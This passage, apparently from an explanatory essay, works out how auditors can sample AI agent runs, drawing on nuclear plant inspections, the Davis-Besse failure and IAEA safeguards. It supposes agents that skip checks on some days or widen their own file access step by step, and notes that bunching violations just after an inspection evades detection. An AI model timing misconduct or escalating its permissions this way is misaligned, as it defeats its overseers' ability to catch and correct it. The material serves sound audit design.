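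The distortion is greatest when the auditor takes a snapshot, as Tippett did. At a random instant, this agent has on average 1.5 short runs and 5 long ones in progress. Long runs make up 77% of what the auditor sees but only 10% of all runs, and the estimate comes out at 18%. This was not a problem for Tippett, who wanted the share of time that looms stood idle. An auditor who wants the share of runs can weight each run in the snapshot by 1 divided by its duration, or count runs by when they start. Following those runs to their end is easy in stored logs, but an auditor watching live may have to keep watching for five hours after the window closes.

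Even that rule isn't enough when a problem develops over several runs. The agent might give itself slightly wider access to the team's files every day for a week, each time for a plausible reason. An auditor who watched scattered hours would see one or two harmless-looking steps. To see the pattern, the auditor needs a window that lasts the whole week, though it can cover one project instead of everything the agent does.

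Cost is another reason for longer windows. Suppose that each live visit takes two hours to set up, and that the auditor has 120 hours in all. That is enough for ten ten-hour windows or forty one-hour windows. The forty short windows cover only 400 runs, but with a ρ of 0.05 these are worth 276 independent runs, still well above the 168 from the long windows. The best length lies between the two. If each window costs C to set up and each run costs c to observe, the variance for a given budget is lowest when the number of runs per window is:

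n = √((C/c) × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

The two-hour set-up takes as long as observing 20 runs, so C/c is 20 and the best n is about 19.5, or about two hours of observation. Thirty windows of two hours each would use exactly the 120 hours, including set-up, and give the same precision as 308 independent runs. The formula holds ρ fixed and applies only to the precision of an average, so it doesn't help with bursts or slow build-ups.

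### Random, evenly spaced and stratified dates

Tippett's successors had to decide when to observe workers. *A work sampling investigation of white collar workers (female-clerical)* (2022), a 1958 thesis later put online, lists random, systematic (evenly spaced) and stratified sampling as three common methods. The methods differ most when behaviour follows a cycle.

Suppose the agent skips its check in 17% of runs on Fridays, when the researchers are hurrying to finish, and in 3% on every other day. The weekly average is still 5%, but an auditor who always visits on a Tuesday will report about 3%, with a narrow margin of error.

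Evenly spaced windows fail in this way when the interval matches the cycle. Windows every seven days always fall on the same weekday, while windows every eight days reach every weekday within seven weeks. Even spacing is otherwise a good way to catch bursts, because it prevents windows from bunching. If the auditor spaces the 288 one-hour windows about 30 hours apart from a random starting point, the chance of overlapping the 16-hour spell rises from 43% to 56%.

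Random dates can't lock onto a cycle, but with ten randomly chosen days there is still a 21% chance that none is a Friday.

In stratified sampling, the auditor fixes how many windows fall on each day of the week and picks the dates at random within those limits. Suppose the auditor has fourteen ten-hour windows, or 1,400 runs. The margin of error is 2.8 points if all the dates are picked at random without those limits, and 1.1 points with two windows on each day of the week. Stratifying helps this much because the difference between Fridays and other days accounts for all of the agent's intra-window correlation. The rates for the seven days have a variance of 0.0024, about 5% of the variance of a single run. A real agent would also differ from one Friday to the next, and stratifying by day of the week would not remove that variation.

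Stratification only helps with cycles that the auditor has thought of. A reasonable compromise is to divide the year into equal blocks, pick a random time within each, and balance the picks across weekdays and hours. This keeps most of the coverage of even spacing without fixing the interval. An auditor who adds extra Fridays, perhaps because they seem risky, must still give Friday results only one-seventh of the weight in the overall average.

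### When the task mix changes

Differences between tasks can matter even more than differences between days. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November report on how the company's own researchers use coding agents, estimates that the agents succeeded without human help in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code for inference and serving (running finished models and delivering their answers to users). The 79% and 25% figures cover 1 August to 18 October, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

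Suppose the imaginary agent succeeds at 79% of monitoring tasks, 35% of launching tasks and 25% of code-writing tasks. In the spring, 60% of its tasks are monitoring, 20% are launching and 20% are writing code, so its overall success rate is 0.6 × 79 + 0.2 × 35 + 0.2 × 25, or 59%. By autumn the researchers trust it with harder work, and the mix is 20% monitoring, 30% launching and 50% writing code. Its overall success rate drops to 39%, although its rate for each type of task hasn't changed.

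The invented drop of 20 points is nearly as large as the real improvement OpenAI reports on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, where unaided success rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. EconoTimes notes OpenAI's caution that researchers may have changed what they assigned to agents, so the rise can't be attributed to capability alone. An earlier report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) from September, shows that the mix of tasks had been shifting. Writing code for research and infrastructure dominated agent use in January, and technical help and the monitoring of runs had grown notably by August.

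The success rates are uncertain. For the September report, OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether each task had succeeded and left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. If unclear outcomes are more common for some kinds of work than others, comparing them may give biased results. The November comparison used an updated method.

An auditor who knows the true task mix can correct for an unrepresentative sample by reweighting. Suppose the windows all fell in the spring and covered 600 monitoring tasks, 200 launches and 200 coding tasks, but the auditor wants a figure for the autumn. Company records show that the autumn mix is 20% monitoring, 30% launches and 50% coding. The auditor calculates the success rate for each type of task, multiplies it by that type's share in the autumn, and adds up the results. This gives 39% instead of the raw 59%. The correction makes the estimate less precise,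 because coding tasks now carry half the weight but only 200 were observed. Even if the runs are independent, the margin of error is 3.7 points, compared with 3.0 for 1,000 tasks drawn at random from the autumn.

Reweighting works only if the agent's success rate within each type stays the same, which is less likely with broad types. Suppose the auditor had grouped monitoring and launching as "running training jobs". In the spring, when most of those tasks were monitoring, the combined success rate was 68%. Applying that rate to the autumn would give an overall estimate of 46.5%, which corrects only part of the error. OpenAI's broad categories also combine tasks with different success rates. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) gives rates of 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure, a much narrower spread than the 25% to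 79% for individual tasks. Using narrower types reduces this problem but leaves fewer runs of each type to measure.

Weighting cannot make up for a type of task that the auditor never observed. Suppose the windows had contained no coding tasks. Monitoring and launching would contribute 26 points to the autumn success rate, but coding, the other half of the agent's work, could succeed every time or never. From the windows alone, the auditor could say only that the overall rate lies between 26% and 76%. Assuming that coding succeeded as often as the other two types combined would give 53%, well above the true 39%. Using the coding success rate of another company's agent would give a more plausible number, but it would rest on an assumption about how alike the two agents are.

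## Nuclear power plants: visiting review teams and resident inspectors

Teams of outside experts visit American nuclear power plants by appointment. Each visit is one long observation window of two or three weeks, and the full team may not return for years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the government's safety regulator, also stations its own inspectors at the plants, where they examine a small sample of the work in many short windows throughout the year.

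Visiting review teams and resident inspectors at nuclear plants both have written rules for choosing what to watch and when. The comparison with AI agents is limited because a plant changes more slowly, and because its staff, but not its reactor, can behave better when watched. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, resident inspectors missed serious damage for years, and later investigations help explain why.

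### How a visiting team works

The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), whose members run nuclear plants, began voluntary peer reviews with a pilot programme in 1991. Members must now host these reviews, according to Nuclear Engineering International, which counted more than 500 of them. WANO made the reviews more frequent after the Fukushima accident of 2011. Nuclear Plant Journal (2018) reports that each member now receives a review every four years from a team outside its own organisation, with a follow-up after two. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), an American industry body, also runs its own reviews.

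WANO and INPO keep their reports confidential. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is more open about its Operational Safety Review Teams (OSARTs), which visit plants by invitation. Its published guidelines describe in detail how a visit works.

Under the IAEA's *OSART Guidelines* (2022), the request for a mission should arrive 18 to 24 months before it starts. The team leader and a deputy then spend three days at the plant, 12 to 18 months before the mission, to agree its scope and teach the staff how the reviewers will work. The staff practise observing work and writing up problems, and some can join a mission elsewhere. The plant then assesses itself against the IAEA's safety standards and sends the team an information package at least a month before the mission. If the plant finds a shortcoming, it can present this as a "self-identified issue" with a plan to fix it, and the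 team decides whether it agrees.

IAEA's *How to OSART* (2023) describes a team of up to 16 experts, none of them nationals of the host country. Reviewers should have at least ten years of nuclear experience, including five as a supervisor or manager in the area they review. They divide the plant into ten core areas, including operations, maintenance, chemistry, training and emergency preparedness. Operations gets two reviewers because it is such a large part of the work. Each reviewer has a counterpart on the plant's staff, who should have no other duties during the visit.

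A mission lasts about two and a half weeks, but the typical timetable includes only nine full days of review. The team tours the plant on the first Monday, then reviews it from Tuesday to Friday and throughout the following working week. It spends most of the remaining time drafting its conclusions and discussing them with the plant. On a normal review day, the reviewers meet their counterparts at the plant at 4 pm to agree on the day's facts. They then write their reports and hold a team meeting from 5 to 6 pm. The timetable includes no time for watching night shifts or weekend work, although each reviewer arranges a more detailed schedule with their counterpart and could include some.

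The nine days fall within a single stretch of eleven. If a plant received one such visit every four years, at a time unrelated to its problems, the chance that the visit overlapped a particular 30-day problem would be (30 + 11)/1,461, or about 3%. A problem that lasts for years will overlap almost any visit, so finding it depends on whether the reviewers look in the right place and understand what they see.

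### How observations become findings

OSART reviewers read documents, interview staff and watch people work, and the IAEA gives priority to watching. It advises them to choose jobs that matter to safety, are complex enough to have a written procedure and involve several departments. It also advises them to start watching early in the visit, so they have time to follow up any concerns.

Suppose a reviewer sees a technician skip a step in a procedure, and a colleague finds an outdated copy of another procedure in use. Both reviewers note what they saw and confirm it with their counterparts that afternoon. If more cases turn up, the team groups them and writes one sentence describing their common problem, perhaps that managers do not ensure that staff follow current procedures. The team lists the supporting facts, explains how the problem could affect safety and cites the relevant IAEA standard.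 It then makes a recommendation or a milder suggestion, depending on how much the problem matters. A finding should rest on at least one fact about how people or equipment performed, so a gap in the paperwork is not enough.

In its guidelines, the IAEA tells reviewers that the performance of several individuals is likely to be representative of everyone in the same discipline or group. This is a strong assumption that performance is highly correlated among people who share training, managers and procedures. If it is wrong, the team may treat one technician's poor performance on one morning as a problem with the whole organisation. The IAEA asks reviewers to support a finding with several facts but doesn't require a margin of error. It relies on experienced reviewers to challenge one another at the daily meetings.

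A follow-up mission usually takes place 12 to 18 months later and lasts four or five days. The team leader, the deputy and one to four of the original reviewers judge whether the plant has resolved each issue, made satisfactory progress on it or made too little progress. If there are ten or more issues and the plant has made too little progress on more than half of them, the IAEA recommends another follow-up a year later.

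World Nuclear News' *IAEA highlights effectiveness of peer safety reviews* reports the IAEA's claim that plants have resolved or made satisfactory progress on over 95% of issues by the time of the follow-up. This suggests that plants act on the teams' advice. But the IAEA is grading the response to its own advice, and "satisfactory progress" can include a recent fix whose effect nobody has fully assessed. The figure also excludes any problem that the first team missed.

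### Outages and simulator sessions

A typical reactor runs for a year or more between refuelling outages. During an outage, workers open equipment they can't reach while the reactor is running, and they do many unusual jobs in a short time. A review team that visits in a normal week sees none of this work. The IAEA expects the plant to keep to its established work schedule during a mission so that reviewers can see typical activities. This makes sense for judging everyday work, but reviewers learn less about how the plant copes with its busiest weeks.

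Reviewers can examine the records of an outage afterwards. According to IAEA's *Types of OSART missions*, missions to operating plants usually wait until after the first year of operation and, for most common reactor types, the first refuelling outage, so the plant has had at least one outage by then. WANO's *Peer review a potent catalyst for change* describes a 2015 peer review of a Kansai Electric station in Japan, which revealed that changes at the station had unexpectedly weakened its management of safety during shutdowns and the performance of its staff. WANO presents this as a success story, so it is poor evidence of how often reviews catch such problems.

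The NRC's *Risk-Informed Baseline Inspection Program* (2026) lists three inspection procedures for each refuelling outage, covering the outage work, radiation safety, and the plant's own examinations of components such as pipes and pressure vessels. Regional offices can sometimes postpone other inspections into the next year, but not those tied to an outage.

Control-room crews can go for years without facing a serious emergency, but an instructor can simulate one while observers are visiting. WANO (2017) made it a priority to add observations of crews in abnormal conditions to its reviews of operating plants. Until then, its regional centres had all included them only in reviews before start-up. A simulator session tests whether a crew can handle an emergency it expects, but is less informative about whether the same crew would notice the first faint signs of one on a night shift after months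 of routine operation.

### Inspectors who stay

The NRC normally assigns two resident inspectors to a site with one or two reactors and three to a site with three. NRC's *Light-Water Reactor Inspection Program* (2026) requires at least one of them, or a suitable substitute, to cover the site each normal working day, and says gaps in qualified coverage should not exceed three consecutive working days. Residents can stay at a site for up to ten years; a 1998 policy set the limit at seven. A resident who stays that long learns how the plant works but may also come to accept bad practices there as normal.

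Weekday inspections are easy to predict, so the NRC also asks for at least 50 hours a year of "deep backshift" inspection at each site, which covers weekends, shared holidays, and weeknights between about 6 pm and 6 am. Inspectors should stay at least several hours each time and avoid a predictable pattern. They should also vary the days and conditions, so that some visits fall during outages and others during normal operation.

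The 50-hour minimum is a reasonable check on crews' habits but a poor way to catch a problem confined to one night. Nights, weekends and holidays make up about two-thirds of the year, so 50 hours, or about 13 four-hour visits, covers less than 1% of that time. If five crews shared the off-hours work equally, one of them regularly cut corners, and the visits fell at random, there would be about a 5% chance that every visit missed that crew. If the trouble occurred on only one night in the year, the chance of an inspector being there would be about 3%.

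Residents can walk into the control room without warning, which a visiting team can't do in the same way. However, they can't always only observe. An NRC inspector who sees an unsafe practice under way has to tell the plant promptly and try to stop it, even if this interferes with later enforcement.

### How much they inspect, and how they choose it

The NRC's baseline programme sets the minimum inspection for every operating plant. Under one of its procedures, NRC's *Equipment Alignment* (2026), inspectors walk along safety systems to check that equipment such as valves and switches is in the correct position. They do this for part of a system 8 to 14 times a year at most sites, and for one complete system. Under another, NRC's *Testing and Maintenance of Equipment Important to Risk* (2026), the budget covers 34 to 47 tests a year at most sites, with a minimum of 30 to 35, and allows 181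 to 207 hours for them, or roughly five hours per test.

The numbers for equipment alignment have changed since NRC's *Equipment Alignment* (2020), which took effect in January 2021, and NRC's *Equipment Alignment* (2023), which took effect in January 2024.

| In force from | Minimum partial checks a year | Budgeted range | Total hours budgeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2021 | 12 | 12 to 16 | 68 to 92 |
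| January 2024 | 10 | 10 to 14 | 52 to 68 |
| July 2026 | 8 | 8 to 14 | 72 to 88 |

Between the last two versions, the NRC moved to fewer, longer partial checks, reducing the minimum number from ten to eight and raising the time for each from four hours to seven. An inspector with seven hours can examine a system more thoroughly, but eight checks cover fewer systems on fewer days. The new budget would not cover the top of the range, because 14 checks of seven hours would take 98 hours. In 2025, the NRC also removed its guidance to aim for a "nominal" number of samples, so inspectors now work to the minimum unless they have a reason to do more. The NRC attributes this change to the ADVANCE Act, a 2024 law on nuclear energy.

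If inspectors picked eight checks at random and found no faults, they could say with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 31% of such checks would reveal a fault. Thirty checks with no faults would lower that limit to about 10%.

The NRC asks inspectors to choose a "smart" sample, concentrated on the equipment and activities that could pose the greatest risk to the public, rather than one designed to estimate an average. Inspectors choose it using the plant's risk analysis (a mathematical model of how combinations of failures could lead to an accident), experience from other plants, and their knowledge of current work. A resident inspector might check a backup pump on the day workers take the main pump apart, because the plant is then relying on the backup. The NRC reasons that a plant's processes are effective if they deal properly with the items that matter most.

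That reasoning is convincing when the same people handle both important and routine jobs, but weaker if the plant takes special care with anything it expects inspectors to choose. Any gaps in the risk analysis also carry over to the sample. The NRC warns that ranking equipment by risk may not fully capture the importance of passive parts, which work without moving or switching on, or of barriers (a reactor vessel is both) that hold in radioactive material.

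Inspectors do not have to fill their quota with trivial work. If a plant has made no significant temporary changes, they can skip that part of the inspection and record why. If something risky happens after they have met the minimum, they should still examine it. These rules save time for important work, but they also make the number of completed samples a poor measure of how closely inspectors have examined a plant.

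Poor results lead to more inspection. The NRC grades findings by significance, from green through white and yellow to red, and combines the grades with performance figures that the plant reports. A finding worse than green, or a reported figure beyond a set limit, generally brings a supplemental inspection, whose size depends on how badly the plant has performed. The NRC describes the baseline programme as "indicative and not diagnostic", so inspectors first look for signs of trouble and search for root causes in the supplemental inspections. This concentrates inspection hours where trouble has already appeared, but it only works if someone recognises the first sign as significant.

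If a plant has hosted an OSART mission, the NRC can make a one-time reduction in certain overlapping baseline inspections, by 25% or 50% depending on the subject. It does not give the same credit for a plant's self-assessment.

| | OSART mission | NRC resident inspectors |
|---|---|---|
| Time at the plant | Nine full days of review | Working days throughout the year |
| Notice | Request 18 to 24 months ahead | Residents need not announce inspections |
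| Nights and weekends | No review in the typical timetable | At least 50 hours a year per site, shared with visiting inspectors |
| Choice of what to watch | By subject area and reviewers' judgement | By risk, with yearly minimums |
| After a problem | Follow-up, usually after 12 to 18 months | Supplemental inspection if serious enough |

### What inspectors missed at Davis-Besse

The reactor at Davis-Besse has a steel lid, called the vessel head, with nozzles through which the control rods pass. The cooling water contains boric acid, which helps control the nuclear reaction. If a nozzle cracks and leaks, the acid can collect on the head and corrode the steel.

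On 5 March 2002, workers repairing cracks in a nozzle happened to find a cavity with a surface area of about 20 to 30 square inches. According to *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, it ran through all 6.63 inches of the carbon steel and stopped at a thin stainless steel liner. The liner had been holding back the reactor's pressure, which it was not designed to do. The operator, FirstEnergy, informed the regulator, the NRC, over the next few days. On 13 March, the NRC set out the steps it expected from FirstEnergy, including getting NRC approval before restarting the plant (NRC, 2002).

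The NRC's residents had seen signs of the problem. During the refuelling outage of 2000, one of them was shown a picture of rust and boric acid on the vessel head. Residents also knew that boric acid was clogging air filters inside the reactor building. The NRC still did not insist on examining the steel under the deposits. Plant staff had mostly attributed the acid to leaks from joints above the head, a familiar problem that did not seem to threaten the head itself.

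Their explanation fitted what the industry already believed. By 1993, the industry and the NRC had considered whether undetected nozzle leaks could badly corrode a vessel head. According to *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, the industry thought this unlikely because someone would detect the leaks before they did serious damage, and the NRC agreed. Anyone who shared that belief could see a heap of boric acid and not take it as a warning.

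Experience from other countries might have corrected it. Working notes from the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force Meeting* (2002) record that the agency had never asked the French why they were replacing their vessel heads, although plants in Sweden, Spain and Japan had also replaced theirs. According to the notes, staff in the NRC's reactor office were also unaware of past experience with boric acid leaks. The notes are rough and were made while the investigation was still under way, when the outcome at Davis-Besse was already known. Even so, asking the French would have taken very little effort.

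Timing also played a part. After other plants found cracked nozzles in 2001, NRC staff wanted Davis-Besse's operator to examine the plant's nozzles by the end of the year. The NRC eventually let the plant run until February 2002. Because a proper examination of the reactor head requires a shutdown, this delayed the discovery. But a delay of several weeks can't explain why nobody had acted on the evidence from the 2000 outage.

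The failure was therefore mainly one of interpretation. Inspectors were at the plant on most working days, and the damage persisted between visits. Ten more inspectors who also believed the deposits were harmless would probably have made the same mistake. A single visitor from a French plant might have been more useful, though it is impossible to know whether that person would have been assigned to the right area or asked about the head.

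Also, nobody had cleaned the whole head and looked at the bare metal. That would have required a targeted examination during an outage, and no number of extra weekday hours could have replaced it. An auditor of an AI agent would make the equivalent mistake by reading hundreds of logs that contain the same odd error message and accepting the company's explanation each time without testing it.

The NRC's task force concluded that the event was preventable. It blamed the industry and the NRC for failing to follow up on experience from other plants, and FirstEnergy for neglecting safety problems at its own plant. It also faulted the NRC for failing to combine information it already had. The Nuclear Information and Resource Service, an anti-nuclear campaign group, was harsher about the regulator. Its *Comments of Nuclear Information and Resource Service* (2002) argued that the lack of effective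 oversight and enforcement had significantly undermined public trust. Better training can help inspectors who misunderstand a warning, but it would not help if the regulator understood it and was reluctant to shut a plant down.

### What changed afterwards

The task force made 51 recommendations, and senior managers endorsed all but two, according to NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. The managers sorted them into four groups, according to *Senior Management Review of the Lessons-Learned Report* (Paperiello, 2002): cracking caused by corrosion, the use of experience from other plants, guidance for inspection and assessment, and the requirements for barriers such as the reactor vessel. None of the four is simply about spending more hours at plants.

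The NRC now encourages inspectors to consult known problems from other plants as they prepare for each procedure. Inspectors use NRC's *Problem Identification and Resolution* (2026) to check whether a plant finds and fixes its own problems. It requires two reviews of trends a year, in-depth follow-up of at least seven selected problems, and a team inspection every three years. It allows 90 to 110 hours for seven to nine follow-ups, which gives inspectors more than ten hours on each problem, long enough to question the plant's explanation and look for earlier cases.

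Another rule has the opposite effect. Since a 2005 revision, the NRC has told inspectors and regional managers not to track minor findings themselves. They pass these to the plant, which has to record them and look for patterns. This keeps small faults from taking up too much of the inspectors' time, but the plant may be the least inclined to see that ten small faults have one serious cause. Inspectors can still include minor findings in the twice-yearly trend review, which gives them one regular chance to look for a common cause.

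Auditors of AI agents could run into the same difficulty if each of them sees one harmless-looking step and nobody reads their notes together.

### For and against announced visits

The best argument for announced visits is that they make expert help possible. The IAEA wants interviews to be open discussions between peers, and reviewers don't name the people they watch. A maintenance worker may tell an engineer from another country about a shortcut everyone uses, but keep quiet in front of an official who can punish the plant. WANO relies on confidentiality for the same reason. Notice also gives the plant time to gather documents and make the right staff available, which matters when a reviewer has only nine days.

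Preparing for a review can itself make a plant safer. For example, a plant might discover during its self-assessment that half its emergency procedures are out of date and correct them before the team arrives. The reviewers never see the fault, so they form a better impression of the plant than they would have six months earlier. That is a success if the goal is to make the plant safer, but an auditor who wants to know how an organisation normally behaves should treat the improvement as a source of bias.

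The NRC announces most inspections by visiting staff for similar practical reasons. It does not give notice when doing so could reasonably defeat the purpose of the inspection, and its resident inspectors do not have to give notice at all. Inspectors who look for diverted nuclear material have a stronger reason to arrive unannounced, because they must consider that a government may be deliberately hiding something.

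Critics of announced visits worry that plants will stage their performance. With well over a year's notice, a plant can schedule its best crew and postpone awkward work. Researchers have measured similar effects in hospitals. The IAEA expects the plant to follow its normal schedule, but this is hard to enforce because reviewers depend on the plant to tell them what is normal. They can, however, compare the work they see with older records, check for a backlog of postponed jobs, and ask different people the same question.

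Staff can fake attentiveness for a day much more easily than a plant can convincingly rewrite years of maintenance records or repair a corroded vessel. In 2007, security officers at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania were inattentive on duty, which few guards would be in front of a visitor. After reviewing that case, the NRC began requiring inspectors based in its regional offices to read all open allegations about the areas they are going to inspect. A worker's tip can direct an inspector to a time and place that no sampling plan would have included.

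Keeping results confidential may well encourage people to speak openly, but it makes it harder to judge how well the visits work. The IAEA restricts an OSART report at first and releases it after 90 days, unless the host country asks to keep it restricted. IAEA's *What happens after an OSART mission?* notes that many host countries and plants publish their reports. Outsiders usually can't check whether a WANO or INPO review found a problem before it became an accident, or how often a plant with a good review later got into trouble.

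WANO has begun to rely less on occasional visits alone. Its *Overview of Services* describes a model in which WANO continuously monitors each plant's performance, discusses the results with the plant and adjusts its support accordingly. This could reveal a decline in the years between reviews, as long as the plant measures the right things and reports them honestly.

Advance notice also affects how much weight a result deserves. If a team finds people ignoring procedures after the plant has had a year to prepare, the habit is probably well established. A clean result is harder to interpret because it could come from a good plant or from a mediocre one that prepared well. Unannounced visits, such as the NRC's on nights and weekends, help to tell the two apart. They are most useful when the same inspectors watch the same kind of work with and without notice, since a large gap between the results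 would suggest that staff changed their behavior for the announced inspections.

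## Nuclear material safeguards: random inspections and the chance of detection

The IAEA's safeguards inspectors check that governments are not secretly diverting civilian nuclear material into weapons. Unlike the agency's visiting safety reviewers, they have to plan for a host government that may be lying to them.

Most faults in an AI agent are accidental and not timed to avoid an audit. But an auditor may also have to consider whether a company, or the agent itself, is evading scrutiny. Nuclear safeguards inspectors deal with evasion by choosing the size of violation they want to catch, how soon they need to catch it, and how large a chance of missing it they will accept. They then work out how much to inspect.

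### How much material, and how soon

The IAEA's 2022 Safeguards Glossary defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount of nuclear material from which someone might be able to make a nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in manufacture. It also estimates the "conversion time", the time a state would need to turn each kind of material into the metal parts of a weapon. The 2001 edition set goals for how quickly IAEA inspectors should detect a sudden diversion.

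| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same, in compounds such as oxides | As above | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same, in irradiated fuel | As above | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

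These goals determine how often inspectors visit. A state that could make weapon parts from its material within weeks gets more frequent inspections than one that would need most of a year. For the most dangerous material, the gap between inspections is still longer than the conversion time, which is the time needed to make the parts. A state that diverted plutonium metal the day after a monthly inspection could finish the parts about three weeks before the next one, though it would still have to assemble the weapon.

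The IAEA allows itself more time in countries where it has found no sign of undeclared material or activities. Since 2014, it has written a separate plan for each country, based on the ways that country could obtain weapon material.

Inspectors also distinguish between an abrupt diversion, in which a state takes a significant quantity at once, and a protracted one, in which it takes small amounts over months. They can look for a protracted diversion when they check the year's accounts against a physical inventory. They need inspections between these inventories to catch an abrupt diversion in time.

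### How many containers to check

Suppose a store holds 200 containers, each of which should contain 0.8 kg of plutonium. To obtain 8 kg, a thief has to empty ten of them, perhaps filling them with something worthless. An inspector measures n containers chosen at random from the total of N. Each emptied container has a chance of 1 − n/N of escaping the sample. If D containers are empty, the chance that all of them escape is approximately:

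(1 − n/N)^D

The inspector sets this equal to β, the chance of missing the theft that the inspector is willing to accept, and solves for n:

n = N(1 − β^(1/D))

With N = 200 containers, D = 10 of them empty and β = 0.1, the formula gives a sample size of 41.1. The IAEA rounds this up to 42, although by exact calculation 41 containers are just enough for a 90% chance of including an empty one. The IAEA commonly plans for a 20%, 50% or 90% chance, which in this store requires 5, 14 or 42 containers respectively.

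The chance of detection depends heavily on the number of falsified items. If each container held 8 kg, the thief would need to empty only one, and the inspector would have to measure 180 of the 200 to have a 90% chance of finding it. A thief could also take a tenth of the plutonium from each of 100 containers. A random sample of five would then probably include at least one of them, but the inspector would need an instrument precise enough to detect that a tenth was missing. The IAEA therefore divides its samples between quick measurements that can detect an empty container and more precise ones that can detect a small shortage.

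To detect a falsified item, inspectors must select it and then identify it as falsified. The IAEA calls the chance of including a falsified item the selection probability, and the chance that the measurement reveals it the identification probability. The failure at Davis-Besse was in identification. If a measurement reveals an empty container only 80% of the time, measuring 41 containers gives about an 83% chance of detection instead of 90%.

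Unlike the formula for estimating an average rate, this one requires a larger sample when the agent has completed more runs, because a fixed number of forbidden runs is harder to find among more permitted ones. The imaginary agent in the earlier calculations completes 87,600 runs a year. To have a 90% chance of reading at least one of ten forbidden runs, an auditor would have to read about 18,000 runs. If there were only one forbidden run, the auditor would have to read nearly 79,000.

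### From containers to days

The same formula works for dates. Suppose a plant operates for 200 days a year and breaks the rules on ten of them. An inspector who visits on 41 days chosen at random has about a 90% chance of being there on at least one of those ten days. This holds whether the ten days are consecutive or scattered through the year, as long as the inspector picks each visit day separately and the plant doesn't know the dates in advance.

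When the inspector groups the visits or spaces them evenly, the chance of inspecting on a bad day depends on the pattern of bad days. The table shows the chance that 40 days of inspection include at least one bad day.

| How the inspector picks 40 days | Bad days fill two whole weeks | One bad day in each of ten weeks, on varying weekdays | One bad day in each of ten weeks, always the same weekday |
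|---|---|---|---|
| 40 separate days at random | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Eight whole weeks at random | 36% | 92% | 92% |
| The same weekday every week, chosen at random | 100% | 89% | 20% |

As with the imaginary agent, a few long windows are poor at catching a problem that occurs in a burst, and visits on a fixed weekday can miss one that recurs weekly. If the plant learns which weekday the inspector has chosen, it can avoid diverting material on that day for the rest of the year.

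Scattered violations can also be easier to find because they leave evidence on more days. When the IAEA calculates the chance of detecting an event, it considers how long the evidence lasts, which it calls the "persistence time". Suppose each day of violations leaves evidence for four more working days. Ten such days in a row leave evidence on 14 days, and an inspector needs about 30 random visits for a 90% chance of seeing some. Ten spread at least a week apart leave evidence on 50 days, and about nine visits are enough. A plant trying to hide its violations would therefore do better to commit them all at once, ideally just after an inspection.

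Complete, tamper-evident logs change this calculation for AI agents. If the evidence lasts all year, an auditor can find a March violation in December, though perhaps too late to prevent harm.

### Short-notice and unannounced visits

For routine inspections, the IAEA normally gives a country at least 24 hours' notice if the facility handles plutonium or uranium enriched to more than 5%, and a week's notice elsewhere. Under its standard agreements, it can carry out some of these inspections without notice. A "random inspection" takes place on a randomly chosen date, but the IAEA may still announce it in advance. A short-notice random inspection also comes with less warning than normal.

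The IAEA developed short-notice random inspections for plants that make reactor fuel. The operator regularly, often daily, reports the plant's activities, such as deliveries, finished fuel and shipments, to a secure electronic mailbox. During an inspection, the inspector compares these declarations with what is in the building. The operator makes each declaration without knowing whether anyone will check it, and can't easily invent a consistent story after learning of a visit.

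Random inspections make it harder for a state to hide missing uranium by borrowing from another plant. The state might bring in replacement uranium for the day of the inspection, then return it before inspectors count the other plant's stock. To counter this, the IAEA can inspect both plants at the same time or visit at random with too little warning for the state to move the material.

AI companies could adopt something like the mailbox by sending the auditor a digital fingerprint of each day's logs before the auditor draws the dates to examine. A log edited later would no longer match its fingerprint, so the auditor could detect the change without having held a copy of the log.

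Enrichment plants need a different arrangement. These plants increase the share of uranium-235 using thousands of centrifuges, linked in groups called cascades. A plant that makes reactor fuel could make weapon material if its operator changed the connections, so inspectors need to see the cascades. But centrifuge designs are commercially valuable and could help other countries build weapons. For plants that declare enrichment of 5% or less, the IAEA's compromise is "limited frequency unannounced access". It limits how often inspectors enter the cascade halls, but the operator doesn't know when they will come.

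*Implementing Safeguards-by-Design at Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Laughter, McCowan and colleagues, 2012) explains that the operator must let inspectors into the cascade area within two hours of notification. The inspectors compare the pipes with photographs from when the cascade was new, wipe surfaces to collect particles, and measure whether uranium in the pipes has reached 20% enrichment. Two hours should give the operator enough time to cover sensitive equipment but not to reconnect a large cascade. Switzerland's *Safeguards Ordinance of 4 June 2021 (SaO)* (2021) has a similar rule for unannounced inspections, requiring a facility to grant access within two hours of the inspectors' arrival.

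Between visits, inspectors rely on seals, cameras and monitors. They put seals on uranium cylinders, storage rooms and their own instruments, and opening a sealed item leaves a visible sign. Cameras record movements, and monitors at some plants regularly send enrichment readings to the IAEA's headquarters in Vienna. The IAEA calls the aim "continuity of knowledge". If a container's seal is intact, the inspector has good reason to think that nobody has changed the contents since the last visit. But seals give no information about undeclared material, and cameras miss anything outside their view.

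Operators worry about secrecy and disruption because the inspectors are foreign nationals and the plant usually keeps running while they work. Laughter and colleagues suggest planning a fixed route through the building, hiding sensitive equipment behind covers or temporary curtains, and letting staff switch off screens. These measures make access more acceptable to operators but also give them some control over what inspectors see. An AI company might similarly let an auditor read an agent's actions while hiding customers' names and the model's internal details. The auditor would then need a way to confirm that the hidden parts did not contain a violation.

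### When an unannounced visit is too late

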